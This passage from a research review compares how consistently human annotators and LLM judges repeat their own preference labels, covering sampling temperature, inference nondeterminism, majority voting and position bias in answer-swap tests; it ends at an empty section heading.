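Self-agreement remained moderate in later years. Between 2012 and 2016, the average kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.60 for self-agreement and from 0.26 to 0.41 for agreement between judges. Self-agreement was higher on average every year, but not for every language pair. For German-to-English translation in 2014, it was 0.34, compared with 0.37 between judges. If judges had stable views and rated the same items, self-agreement would on average be at least as high as agreement between judges. The likely causes of the exception are sampling error, differences between the items, or judges whose standards shifted.

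Qiu and colleagues also measured people's agreement with themselves and with each other. Repeated ratings by the same person were always within one point of each other, whereas ratings by two different people were that close only 78% to 84% of the time. For similarity of meaning, people repeated their own ratings most often but agreed with each other least (alpha = 0.33). They may have had different but stable ideas of what counts as the same meaning, although 24 repeats are too few to be sure.

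After a longer delay, people may agree with their own earlier labels no more than they agree with other people's. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had people mark errors in German translations and then score each passage from 0 to 100. When the same people repeated the task two months later, their new scores had a correlation of 0.40 with their old ones, compared with 0.48 between two separate groups of annotators. However, one group consisted of bilingual speakers and the other of translators hired through a different company, so the comparison reflects more than the delay. On whether a passage contained any error, self-agreement was slightly higher than agreement between the groups, at 70% against 67%.

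### Why people change their labels

Not every changed answer is a mistake, and the largest of these retests allows a closer look at the causes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) also had people choose between kidney patients. It analyzed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, including six scenarios that appeared twice. On average, participants departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. Like the flip rates for LLM judges, these figures understate how often two answers differ. They correspond to self-agreement of roughly 89% on the most stable scenario and 68% on the least stable.

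**Near-ties.** Answers were most stable when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient, and less stable when the facts were evenly split. Changing an answer on a close call isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who picks X 75% of the time has a real but weak preference for X, yet will match their own earlier choice only 62.5% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be reasonable.

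**Inattention and fatigue** do produce errors. One PRISM annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to the same answer, in which the chatbot had repeated the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that the annotator didn't read it carefully when they scored it 47. But inattention probably isn't the main cause of inconsistency. Keswani and colleagues removed everyone who failed an attention check, and the remaining participants still changed their answers. Those who took longer to decide were also less stable, even after accounting for how difficult they found the scenario, which is hard to attribute to haste. Qiu and colleagues' annotators gave the top similarity score to identical answers in 46 of 48 checks, but changed about a quarter of their ratings when ordinary items were repeated.

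*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compares readings of three Sumerian myths that one expert made months apart. The expert divided the stories in much the same places but gave the parts different labels. The changes weren't random, because the labels followed a similar sequence in each reading, starting one step earlier or later. This is only one reader, but a preference annotator could drift in the same way by becoming stricter about long answers. The data set would then mix two standards, even though each label followed the standard the annotator held at the time.

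The kidney choices provide broader evidence of drift. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The longer the time between two sessions, the less the two models' predictions agreed. Purely random errors would reduce agreement by about the same amount however long the gap, so some people seem to have changed how they decided. Fading memory is unlikely to explain the trend, because most of the choices in each session were new.

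Some participants based their later decisions on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them or grown tired of weighing everything, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. Keswani and colleagues point out that if participants did change their minds, it isn't obvious whether an AI system should follow their earlier or later view.

Annotators can also get better at a task. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how annotation work changed people by having them label the same texts before and after it. If the later labels are better, low self-agreement is a sign of progress. Kocmi and colleagues' annotators worked faster over time, but that doesn't show whether their judgment improved.

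People asked for a rating will usually give one, even if they have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues put 25 of their 44 inconsistent cases in this category, including the ratings of the greeting. They classified another 14 as opinions formed on the spot. For example, one annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind. The researchers assigned these categories by judging the content of each exchange, and the proportions apply only to cases they had already selected as inconsistent.

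### Screening annotators by self-consistency

Developers can use repeated items in a data set to identify unreliable annotators. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that scores annotators by combining their self-agreement with their average agreement with others. The user sets the balance between the two measures and can then give more weight to labels from annotators with higher scores. Someone who always picks the longer answer would still score well on self-agreement, while careful people with unusual opinions would score poorly on agreement with others.

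In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025) looked for inconsistent annotators without using repeated items, and wanted to keep people whose opinions were unusual but coherent. They showed Mistral-7B, a small open model, ten of an annotator's labels for offensive comments and had it predict the rest. If the predictions were poor, they classified the annotator as inconsistent and removed them. At the threshold used for their main comparisons, they kept about 70% of annotators in one data set and 55% in another.

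After this screening, a language model usually predicted each political group's labels more accurately. But Dutta and colleagues had also recalculated the test labels without the removed annotators, so the improvement shows only that the remaining labels were easier to predict. A person who consistently applies a subtle rule may seem erratic if the model can't learn that rule. Screening also changed the mix of opinions, because Democrats generally stayed in the pool at the highest rate.

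Screening can also shift the labels in a particular direction. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied across similar prompts in PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

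Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that inconsistency makes the combined labels too permissive. But their measure of consistency may favor severe raters, because someone who gives every prompt 100 never contradicts themselves, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can vary in both directions. A filter based on this measure could remove raters for giving moderate scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

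Developers can also remove the less stable labels while keeping the people who gave them. After its retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only "much better" labels to train and test its reward model, which left 291 of the 673 labels that favored one answer. The excluded "slightly better" labels were noisier, but they were the ones that could have helped the model learn about close calls.

On the remaining pairs, the reward model correctly predicted the preferences of people whose labels it hadn't trained on 72.8% of the time. In the retest three days later, participants repeated their own "much better" choices 73.9% of the time. The model was therefore about as good at predicting a stranger's strong preference as people were at repeating their own, although it had the advantage of not having to account for ties.

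## How often language models contradict their own earlier labels

Soon after ChatGPT's release, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared the model's consistency with that of people. ChatGPT labeled 6,183 tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by whether a tweet was about content moderation. It labeled each text four times, twice at temperature 1 and twice at 0.2, in a new chat each time. Crowd workers and trained political science students labeled texts from the same collections with the same instructions.

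In a study by Gilardi and colleagues, two crowd workers gave a text the same label 56% of the time on average, and two trained students did so 79% of the time. Two runs of ChatGPT matched 91% of the time at temperature 1 and 97% at temperature 0.2. They called all four figures "intercoder agreement" and concluded that ChatGPT's agreement was higher than that of both groups of people.

But the human figures compare two different people, whose views can differ, while the ChatGPT figures compare one model with itself. If the students held stable views, they would on average have matched their own earlier labels at least 79% of the time, and possibly more than 91%. Nobody retested them, so the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT repeated itself more often than they would have.

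The repeated labels also weren't always accurate. When ChatGPT labeled tweets from January 2023 as relevant or irrelevant to content moderation, it matched the trained students 59% of the time, even excluding tweets on which the students disagreed with each other. Gilardi and colleagues attributed the low agreement to a lack of examples in the prompt.

Later work supports the narrower finding that crowd workers are a weak comparison. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models agreed with human coders about as much as the coders agreed with each other, while crowd workers agreed with the coders less. These results again measure agreement between different labelers, not how often any of them would repeat a label.

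### What a repeat means for a model

A model given the same text in a new session computes nearly the same probabilities as before. Most of the difference between two runs comes from how the software chooses words from those probabilities.

Suppose a judge answers with a single letter and gives A a 70% probability and B 30%. At temperature 1, two runs match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Other positive temperatures raise each probability to the power 1/temperature, then rescale the results to sum to one. At 0.2, the split becomes about 98.6–1.4, and two runs match 97% of the time. At 0, the judge always answers A. Its underlying preference is the same in all three cases, and a judge split 51–49 would also always give the same answer at temperature 0.

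Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random draws, has a similar effect. The judge then makes the same draw every time, even if that draw is unrepresentative. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, called this "fixed randomness" and measured how much a single draw can matter. They had three older models choose the best of five answers to reasoning questions, repeating the test 100 times with different seeds at temperature 0.25. Agreement among the three models ranged from 0.167 to 1.00 across repetitions. Half of the values fell between 0.395 and 0.469 and the extremes were rare, but a researcher who ran the test only once could have gotten an extreme value.

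Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much of a judge's inconsistency comes from the temperature setting. Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each at temperature 0.7. Eleven of them then scored a sample of the essays at temperature 0. The higher temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the model. But each model's average score differed by no more than 9 points between the two settings, so a judge that was too harsh at 0.7 was about as harsh at 0.

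When a judge writes out its reasoning before choosing, randomness can affect the reasoning as well as the verdict. Suppose a judge starts half of its comparisons with factual accuracy and then picks A 95% of the time, and starts the other half with tone and then picks A 25% of the time. Overall it picks A in 60% of runs, so two runs match only 52% of the time. Each comparison still reads as if the answer were clear, because the choice of opening settled most of the uncertainty. In a real example, PaLM 2 gave opposite verdicts on the two summaries of the kitten post, and its reasoning changed along with its verdict.

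At temperature 0, this judge would always start with whichever opening was slightly more probable. Its verdict would be stable, but it could differ from the one the judge reaches most often when sampling.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same verdict

In practice, even temperature 0 leaves some variation because computers round numbers, which means the order of additions can change a sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum post summarizing work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example. On a computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

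Language models add up many numbers to produce each word, usually in a format that rounds them to a few digits. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded the point where two runs of one model diverged. In one run, the next word was "know", with a probability of 49.75%, against 43.91% for "have". In the other, "have" had a probability of 46.65%, against 46.64% for "know". At temperature 0, the model picks the most likely word however small its lead, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word.

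The order of additions changes because providers process several users' requests together in batches. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the software may split up the calculation differently depending on the batch size. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion that this is the main reason hosted models' outputs vary, since the batch size changes with the load on the server. A judge's verdict can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

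Providers can make a model's outputs repeatable, but doing so slows generation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that does this, even above temperature 0 if the user fixes the seed. The mode slowed SGLang by about 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version.

Rounding matters more when a model reasons at length. Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of graphics chips and batch sizes. On a set of competition math problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 setups, and its answers varied in length by thousands of words. For a similar model that didn't reason at length, the standard deviation was under 2 points. With a more precise number format, accuracy on these problems was the same in every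 setup. The experiment covered math and code, so it shows how much the text can vary but not how often a judge's verdict would change. A judge with a strong preference may well reach the same verdict in different words.

Yagubyan tested judges at temperature 0 on 29 pairs of chatbot answers, with ten runs per pair. The share of runs that differed from the most common verdict was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, down from 13.3% at temperature 1, and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, down from 13.9%. Yagubyan attributed the remaining disagreement to batching and rounding, but position bias may also contribute, because the order of the answers varied between runs. The verdicts on one pair split evenly at temperature 0, as they would if the judge always picked the first answer.

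Over longer periods, the model itself may change, because some model names are aliases that a provider can redirect to a new version. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) warn in *Reliability without Validity* that such updates are sometimes unannounced. Sunkavalli's results for named versions suggest how much an update could change scores. On the 1,000-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The change from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was only 19 points.

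A model's standards can shift overnight, faster than the drift over months that may occur in a person's. Developers can check for such shifts by rescoring a fixed set of items on a schedule. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, and the smallest change needed about 100. In another check, with a fixed set of 12 essays, Sunkavalli found that one model had become unavailable partway through the study, which makes an exact repeat impossible. Human annotators can become unavailable too.

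### The same benchmark, with and without sampling

Two studies measured self-agreement on MT-Bench and got very different results. *Rating Roulette* ran three open models three times each on 761 pairs of conversations, with the usual random sampling. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Agreement between people on the same items was 0.48, so Llama 3.1 agreed with itself less than people agreed with each other.

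Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the pairs. On average, any two of its runs therefore agreed at most 74% of the time, which assumes that two of the three runs matched on every remaining pair.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 newer and larger models from nine providers as judges, collecting about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. They measured self-agreement for 17 of the judges, with three to five runs per item at temperature 0. They disabled caching so that providers couldn't return stored answers, and turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could. Average alpha was 0.944 on MT-Bench.

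At that level, two runs probably differed on about 3% to 4% of the items. In *Rating Roulette*, Qwen 3's runs differed on at least 26%.

The models' abilities are unlikely to explain most of this gap, because the two studies used closely related models. Llama 3.1 scored 0.27 in *Rating Roulette*, and Llama 3.3, a later model of the same size, scored 0.954 in the study by Norman and colleagues. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 scored 0.56 with sampling, and an 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.992 at temperature 0 with reasoning turned off. The prompts and the selection of pairs also differed, but the settings probably account for most of the gap. Norman and colleagues report a similar contrast in their review of earlier research, with judges repeating more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 and as few as 70% at temperature 1.

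### Stronger models are not always steadier

With sampling on, the newer models in *Rating Roulette* repeated their earlier judgments more often. For example, when they judged whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen 3. It's hard to tell what does, because there are only three models and they differ in many ways.

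At temperature 0, strength hardly predicted self-agreement on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 items in math, coding and other subjects where one answer is objectively correct.

| Judge | Alpha between runs, MT-Bench | Alpha between runs, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.979 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.896 |
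| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.974 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.892 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 0.868 |
| Average of 17 judges | 0.944 | 0.913 |

Qwen 3 8B, one of the smallest and least accurate judges, repeated its earlier labels most often on both benchmarks. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.4 repeated its labels slightly less often than GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model released almost two years earlier.

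Model strength mattered more on the harder items. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose the correct answer most often, were at least as consistent on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench, while most of the other models were less consistent. A model that can't solve a problem may only slightly favor one answer, so tiny changes in its calculations can change the verdict. Qwen 3 8B doesn't fit this explanation, perhaps because of its strong position bias.

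These figures describe models that do little or no reasoning before the verdict. Norman and colleagues don't claim that the figures apply to judges with full reasoning, and results from Yuan and colleagues suggest that long reasoning would make at least the text less stable.

### Close pairs, and choosing a winner against giving a score

Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were hard to separate by quality. Each pair had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, and the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4 on a 10-point scale. At temperature 1, runs departed from the most common verdict about 14% of the time on average, but this flip rate varied widely between questions. It averaged 2.9% on 14 of the 29 questions, where two runs would match about 94% of the time, and 23.6% on the other 15, where two runs would match about 64% of the time. Across all the questions, two runs would match roughly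 79% of the time.

Yagubyan calls the two groups of questions "easy" and "hard", but sorted the questions by their flip rate. The split therefore shows that the instability is concentrated in some questions, but not that close pairs cause it. The judges also scored each answer separately, and many pairs with almost no gap in average score had high flip rates, which is better evidence that closeness matters.

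Flip rates also varied by subject. They were below 5% for knowledge questions and roleplay, but on coding they were 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini. These figures are rough because each subject had only two to four questions. The pattern resembles the human retest on chatbot answers, in which people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones.

Scores for single answers look less repeatable than choices between two answers. Yagubyan had each judge score every answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10 and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between runs. This share was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini.

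These numbers depend heavily on which answers the judges score. When nearly every answer deserves a 9, the answers differ little in quality, so noise makes up a large share of the variation in scores. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, or 6% to 7% of the scale. The standard deviation for Sunkavalli's judges was not much smaller in proportion, at about 43 points out of 1,000. But the essays they scored ranged from poor to excellent, and for nine of the twelve judges, a single score reached 0.80 on a similar measure of repeatability.

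For close pairs, asking directly for a winner seems to give more stable results than comparing two separate scores. The average score gap between paired answers was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. If every pair had a gap of that size and the noise in the scores followed a bell curve, comparing one score per answer would reverse the usual order 34% to 41% of the time. Direct choices went against the usual winner about 14% of the time.

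Yagubyan takes the contrast as a warning that forcing a choice can make a trivial difference look decisive. It could also mean that a side-by-side comparison reveals differences that a 10-point scale is too coarse to record. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, because both predict a small gap and a fairly stable winner.

### What a majority vote repairs

To estimate how many runs a majority vote needs, Yagubyan drew smaller sets of votes from the 50 collected for each question. A single vote matched the 50-vote verdict 86.6% of the time. Agreement rose to 90% with about three votes, 95% with 11, and 97% with 20.

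The average of 11 votes covers both stable and unstable questions, which again differed widely. For the stable group, three votes reached 95%. The unstable group needed 15 votes to reach even 90%, and more than 50 to reach 95%. A majority vote needs more runs when the judge's verdicts are closer to evenly split. If a judge picks A in 90% of runs, a majority of three votes picks A 97% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's least stable question had a flip rate of 46%, and with a 54–46 split it takes more than 400 votes to find the more common verdict 95% of the time.

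When a judge's labels for a pair split almost evenly across repeated runs, the split is more informative than the majority label, because it shows that the judge rates the two answers as nearly equal. Lee and colleagues got the same kind of information with less computation by reading the probabilities of the two labels directly. When the judge writes out its reasoning first, those probabilities reflect only one line of argument, so several runs are still useful.

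Voting can also improve accuracy, though only modestly in *Rating Roulette*. On the test of whether summaries were consistent with their sources, accuracy averaged over the two kinds of summary changed as follows:

| Judge | One sampled run | Majority of three runs | One run without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

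The majority vote did better than a single run for all three models. Turning off sampling removed the inconsistency but left accuracy about the same as in a typical sampled run. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the normal variation between sampled runs, so the drop is weak evidence for the trade-off between consistency and performance that *Rating Roulette* describes.

Voting does not remove systematic error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays an average of 189 points below the human scores. With typical run-to-run noise, averaging 100 scores would cut the standard deviation from about 43 points to 4, but the result would still be about 189 points below the human scores. Those scores are an imperfect standard because they came from websites that correct practice essays. But the models also differed from each other, by up to 219 points on average for the same essays.

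A judge's stable likes and dislikes would affect preference labels, but uniform harshness wouldn't, because taking 189 points off both answers leaves the same winner. Sunkavalli separated the two and found that each judge's lasting tendency to rate particular essays higher or lower than the other judges did accounted for nearly twice as much variance as differences between runs, which are the only part that repeated voting removes.

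Yagubyan's two judges show the same limit. Their 50-vote majorities agreed on only 76% of the pairs. Those majorities should contain little random error on most questions, so more votes from the same two models would resolve few of the disagreements.

### People and models side by side

With sampling on, language models repeat their preference labels about as often as people do, or somewhat more. At temperature 0 they repeat them far more often, largely because the model picks its most likely label even when another is almost as likely. Developers who label at temperature 0 do get this extra consistency, but people have no equivalent setting, so the sampled runs are the better comparison with human retests. This comparison is still rough, because the people and the models judged different items.

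| Labeler and task | Type of repeat | How often two labels match | Agreement beyond chance | Comparable with human self-agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing between chatbot answers | Three days later | 68% | Not reported | Human baseline |
| People ranking translations in 2008 | Repeated items in the same project | 69% | 0.54 | Human baseline for a similar task |
| Qwen 3 on MT-Bench, *Rating Roulette* | Sampled runs | At most 74% | 0.56 | Roughly |
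| Llama 3.1 on MT-Bench, *Rating Roulette* | Sampled runs | Not reported | 0.27 | Roughly |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on close pairs, Yagubyan | Temperature 1, order of answers varied | About 79% | Not reported | Roughly, though position bias may lower the figure |
| 17 judges on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues | Temperature 0, little or no reasoning | About 96–97% | 0.94 | No, the setting suppresses random variation |
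| ChatGPT labeling tweets and news, Gilardi and colleagues | Temperature 1 | 91% | Not reported | No, a different task with no human retest |
| Trained students labeling tweets and news, Gilardi and colleagues | Two different people | 79% | Not reported | No, this is inter-rater agreement |

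## Stability when answers are reordered or the request is reworded

A judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still depend on which answer it reads first. Researchers check for this with a swap test:

1. Show the judge a request and two answers, with X first and Y second, and record its choice.
2. Exchange the two answers and leave the rest of the prompt alone.
3. Ask again in a new session.
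4. Compare the choices. If the judge picks the same answer both times, it is consistent on that pair. If it picks whichever answer came first both times, it is first-favoring, and if it picks whichever came second, it is second-favoring.

In this section, a flip is a verdict that changes when the answers are swapped. Yagubyan's flip rate instead covers repeated runs. Only some studies count it as a flip when the judge declares a tie in one order and picks a winner in the other.

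### The first swap tests

Zheng and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and then asked three models to choose between them.

| Judge (2023) | Consistent | First-favoring | Second-favoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
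| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The remaining outputs were in the wrong format. When the two answers were identical, the judges always called a tie, so the position bias appeared only when the answers differed at least slightly.

GPT-4 was more consistent when the answers came from different chatbots. It was consistent on 67.5% of pairs when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, which were close in quality, and on 98.8% when comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Consistency also varied by subject. It was 36% on humanities questions and 42% on writing, but 86% on math and coding, where the judges were more confident, though often wrong. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) also found that GPT-4 contradicted itself more often after a swap when the two answers' scores were closer.

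Lee and colleagues showed three PaLM 2 models pairs of summaries in both orders, using pairs that human annotators had felt confident about. The largest model chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. In those cases, the largest model favored the first summary shown 94% of the time, while the two smaller models favored the second 91% and 99% of the time.

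### Why close pairs flip

A simple model explains the effects of closeness and model size. Suppose a judge thinks X is better than Y by an amount d, which is negative if it prefers Y, and adds a bonus b to whichever answer comes first. X then leads by d + b when it comes first and by d − b when it comes second. The judge picks X in both orders if d is greater than b, and Y in both orders if d is less than −b. Otherwise, the gap it sees is smaller than its bonus, so it picks whichever answer came first and its choice flips when the order is reversed.

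How often a judge changes its choice when the answers are reordered depends on how large a difference in quality it detects between them. A weak model may barely detect a difference that is obvious to people, so it can change its choice often even if it favors one position no more than a strong model does.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested whether the closeness of two texts still affects order consistency in newer models. Six small models compared pairs from two sets of 200 human-rated texts, seeing each pair in both orders. One set was school reading passages, which teachers had rated for how easy they are to understand, and the other was student essays graded from 1 to 6. The table gives order consistency for the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap in human ratings and the quarter with the largest.

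| Judge | Passages, closest | Passages, furthest apart | Essays, closest | Essays, furthest apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 74% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 65% | 94% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 77% | 94% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 78% | 95% |

Every model was less consistent on the closest pairs. Brocai and Becker suspect that a model changes its answer on distant pairs when it treats two texts as similar although people rank them far apart, which fits the model described above.

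Closeness doesn't predict every flip, however. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had judges compare summaries of 200 recent science articles from the *Guardian*, each a tenth of the article's length. The pairs on which judges flipped were barely more alike in wording or meaning than the other pairs, with average similarities of 0.876 and 0.868 on one measure. But nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases of each other, so there was little variation in closeness to detect. Similarly worded summaries can also differ in quality, for example if one gets a key number wrong.

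### Judges from 2025 and 2026

The best recent judges rarely flip on ordinary pairs when the order of the answers is swapped. Norman and colleagues ran this swap test on the same 17 models whose self-agreement they measured, using the same settings, and counted any change of verdict as a flip.

| Judge | Flips on MT-Bench | Flips on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
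| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Average of 17 judges | 9.9% | 17.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually find the correct answer on JudgeBench, and they flip even less often there than on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini often can't find the correct answer on JudgeBench, and its flip rate there is triple its rate on MT-Bench.

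Since the average judge changed about 3% to 4% of its MT-Bench verdicts without a swap, order accounts for perhaps six of the 9.9 percentage points. The split varies by model. Qwen 3 8B almost never changed its verdict when the order stayed the same, so nearly all of its flips came from position. GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict on roughly 6% or 7% of items without a swap, about half its flip rate. Overall, it picked the first answer almost exactly half the time, so its flips went in both directions. Flip counts alone understate the difference between these two models.

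The 2026 figures don't show how much judges have improved since GPT-4's 65%, because GPT-4 was tested on near-identical answers, while MT-Bench includes many pairs in which one answer is clearly better. The results for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, show how much the choice of test matters.

| Pairs that GPT-4o-mini judged | Flips |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues | 12.7% |
| News summaries, article shown first, Zarei and colleagues | 28.0% |
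| JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues | 38.0% |
| News summaries, article shown last, Zarei and colleagues | 45.9% |
| Long texts from a set called WP-Bench | 78.7% |

The last figure comes from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). A judge choosing at random would flip on only half the pairs, so a rate of 78.7% means position determined most of the verdicts.

Other recent judges also flip often when the pairs are close or the task is unusual. When Zarei and colleagues made judges pick a winner, flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, let eight judges declare ties. The most consistent judge gave conflicting verdicts after 24% of swaps, and the average was 31%.

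Position bias is still common in 2026 when the two texts are closely matched. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may be exceptions, but Norman and colleagues measured their low rates on benchmarks where these models can usually find a clear difference. The tests on closely matched texts by Brocai and Becker and by Zarei and colleagues used other, mostly smaller or earlier models.

### The favored position depends on the prompt

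The size and direction of an AI judge's position bias change with the task and the layout of the prompt, so the bias is harder to correct than a constant preference for the first answer.

Zarei and colleagues placed the news article either before or after the two summaries. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. With the article last, those figures were 7% and 26%. In both layouts it favored the summary next to the article. Judges showed this preference in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, though in one of the seven by only a percentage point.

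The position a model favors can also depend on the task. When GPT-5.4-mini changed its choice after the texts were reordered in Brocai and Becker's test, it favored the first text 97% of the time on reading passages and the second text 97% of the time on essays. Both Ministral models also favored the first passage and the second essay, while the Gemma models favored the first text on both tasks.

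Position bias also varies between models on the same task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no position bias on SummEval, a collection of summaries, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second summary. Of the 908 pairs on which Haiku's verdict depended on order, it chose whichever summary came second on 794 and whichever came first on one. A developer who wants to know a judge's position bias has to measure it with the prompt and kind of answers used in practice.

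### Order effects in people

At least one study has tested whether both people and a model give consistent judgments when the order of the answers is swapped. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had three people and GPT-4 judge each pair of chatbot answers in ten Indian languages, with ties allowed. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs, nearly 2,000, with the answers swapped. On average, both the people and GPT-4 were consistent more than 90% of the time.

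That is far above GPT-4's 65% on near-identical answers and the 68% self-agreement in the three-day retest of people choosing between chatbot answers. The pairs were probably easier, because they came from 30 models ranging from GPT-4o to small models with little training in these languages. Watts and colleagues also used the majority vote of three people as the human verdict. If their consistency figure compares majorities, it overstates how stable one person would be.

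*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) compared people and GPT-4 on picking which of two stories was analogous to a third. GPT-4 answered all 18 problems correctly when the right answer came first, but only 13 when it came second. People did equally well in either order. These problems had right answers, though, so the result may not carry over to questions of taste.

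Large sets of human labels sometimes favor the answer in one position. *Style Over Substance* (2023) found that crowd workers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 favored the first answer, while expert annotators favored the second and declared more ties. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators preferred the second answer on 41.6% of tasks and the first on 36.5%.

That five-point gap may not be an order effect, because stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The annotators' separate helpfulness ratings showed a similar gap, 39.3% to 33.9%, which fits this explanation. But they gave those ratings with both answers in front of them, so reading order could have affected the ratings too. Only showing the same pairs in the opposite order would settle the question. Labels collected in one order also can't show how often annotators would change their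 choice if the order were reversed, since changes toward the first answer and changes toward the second cancel out in the totals.

Researchers would have to retest the same people with and without swapping the answers to separate order effects from people's ordinary inconsistency. The evidence so far suggests that order affects people less than it affected most 2023 models. It is unknown whether order also affects people less than it affects the best 2026 judges, because Norman and colleagues, Zarei and colleagues, and Brocai and Becker ran their swap tests only on models.

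### Instructions, names and tie options

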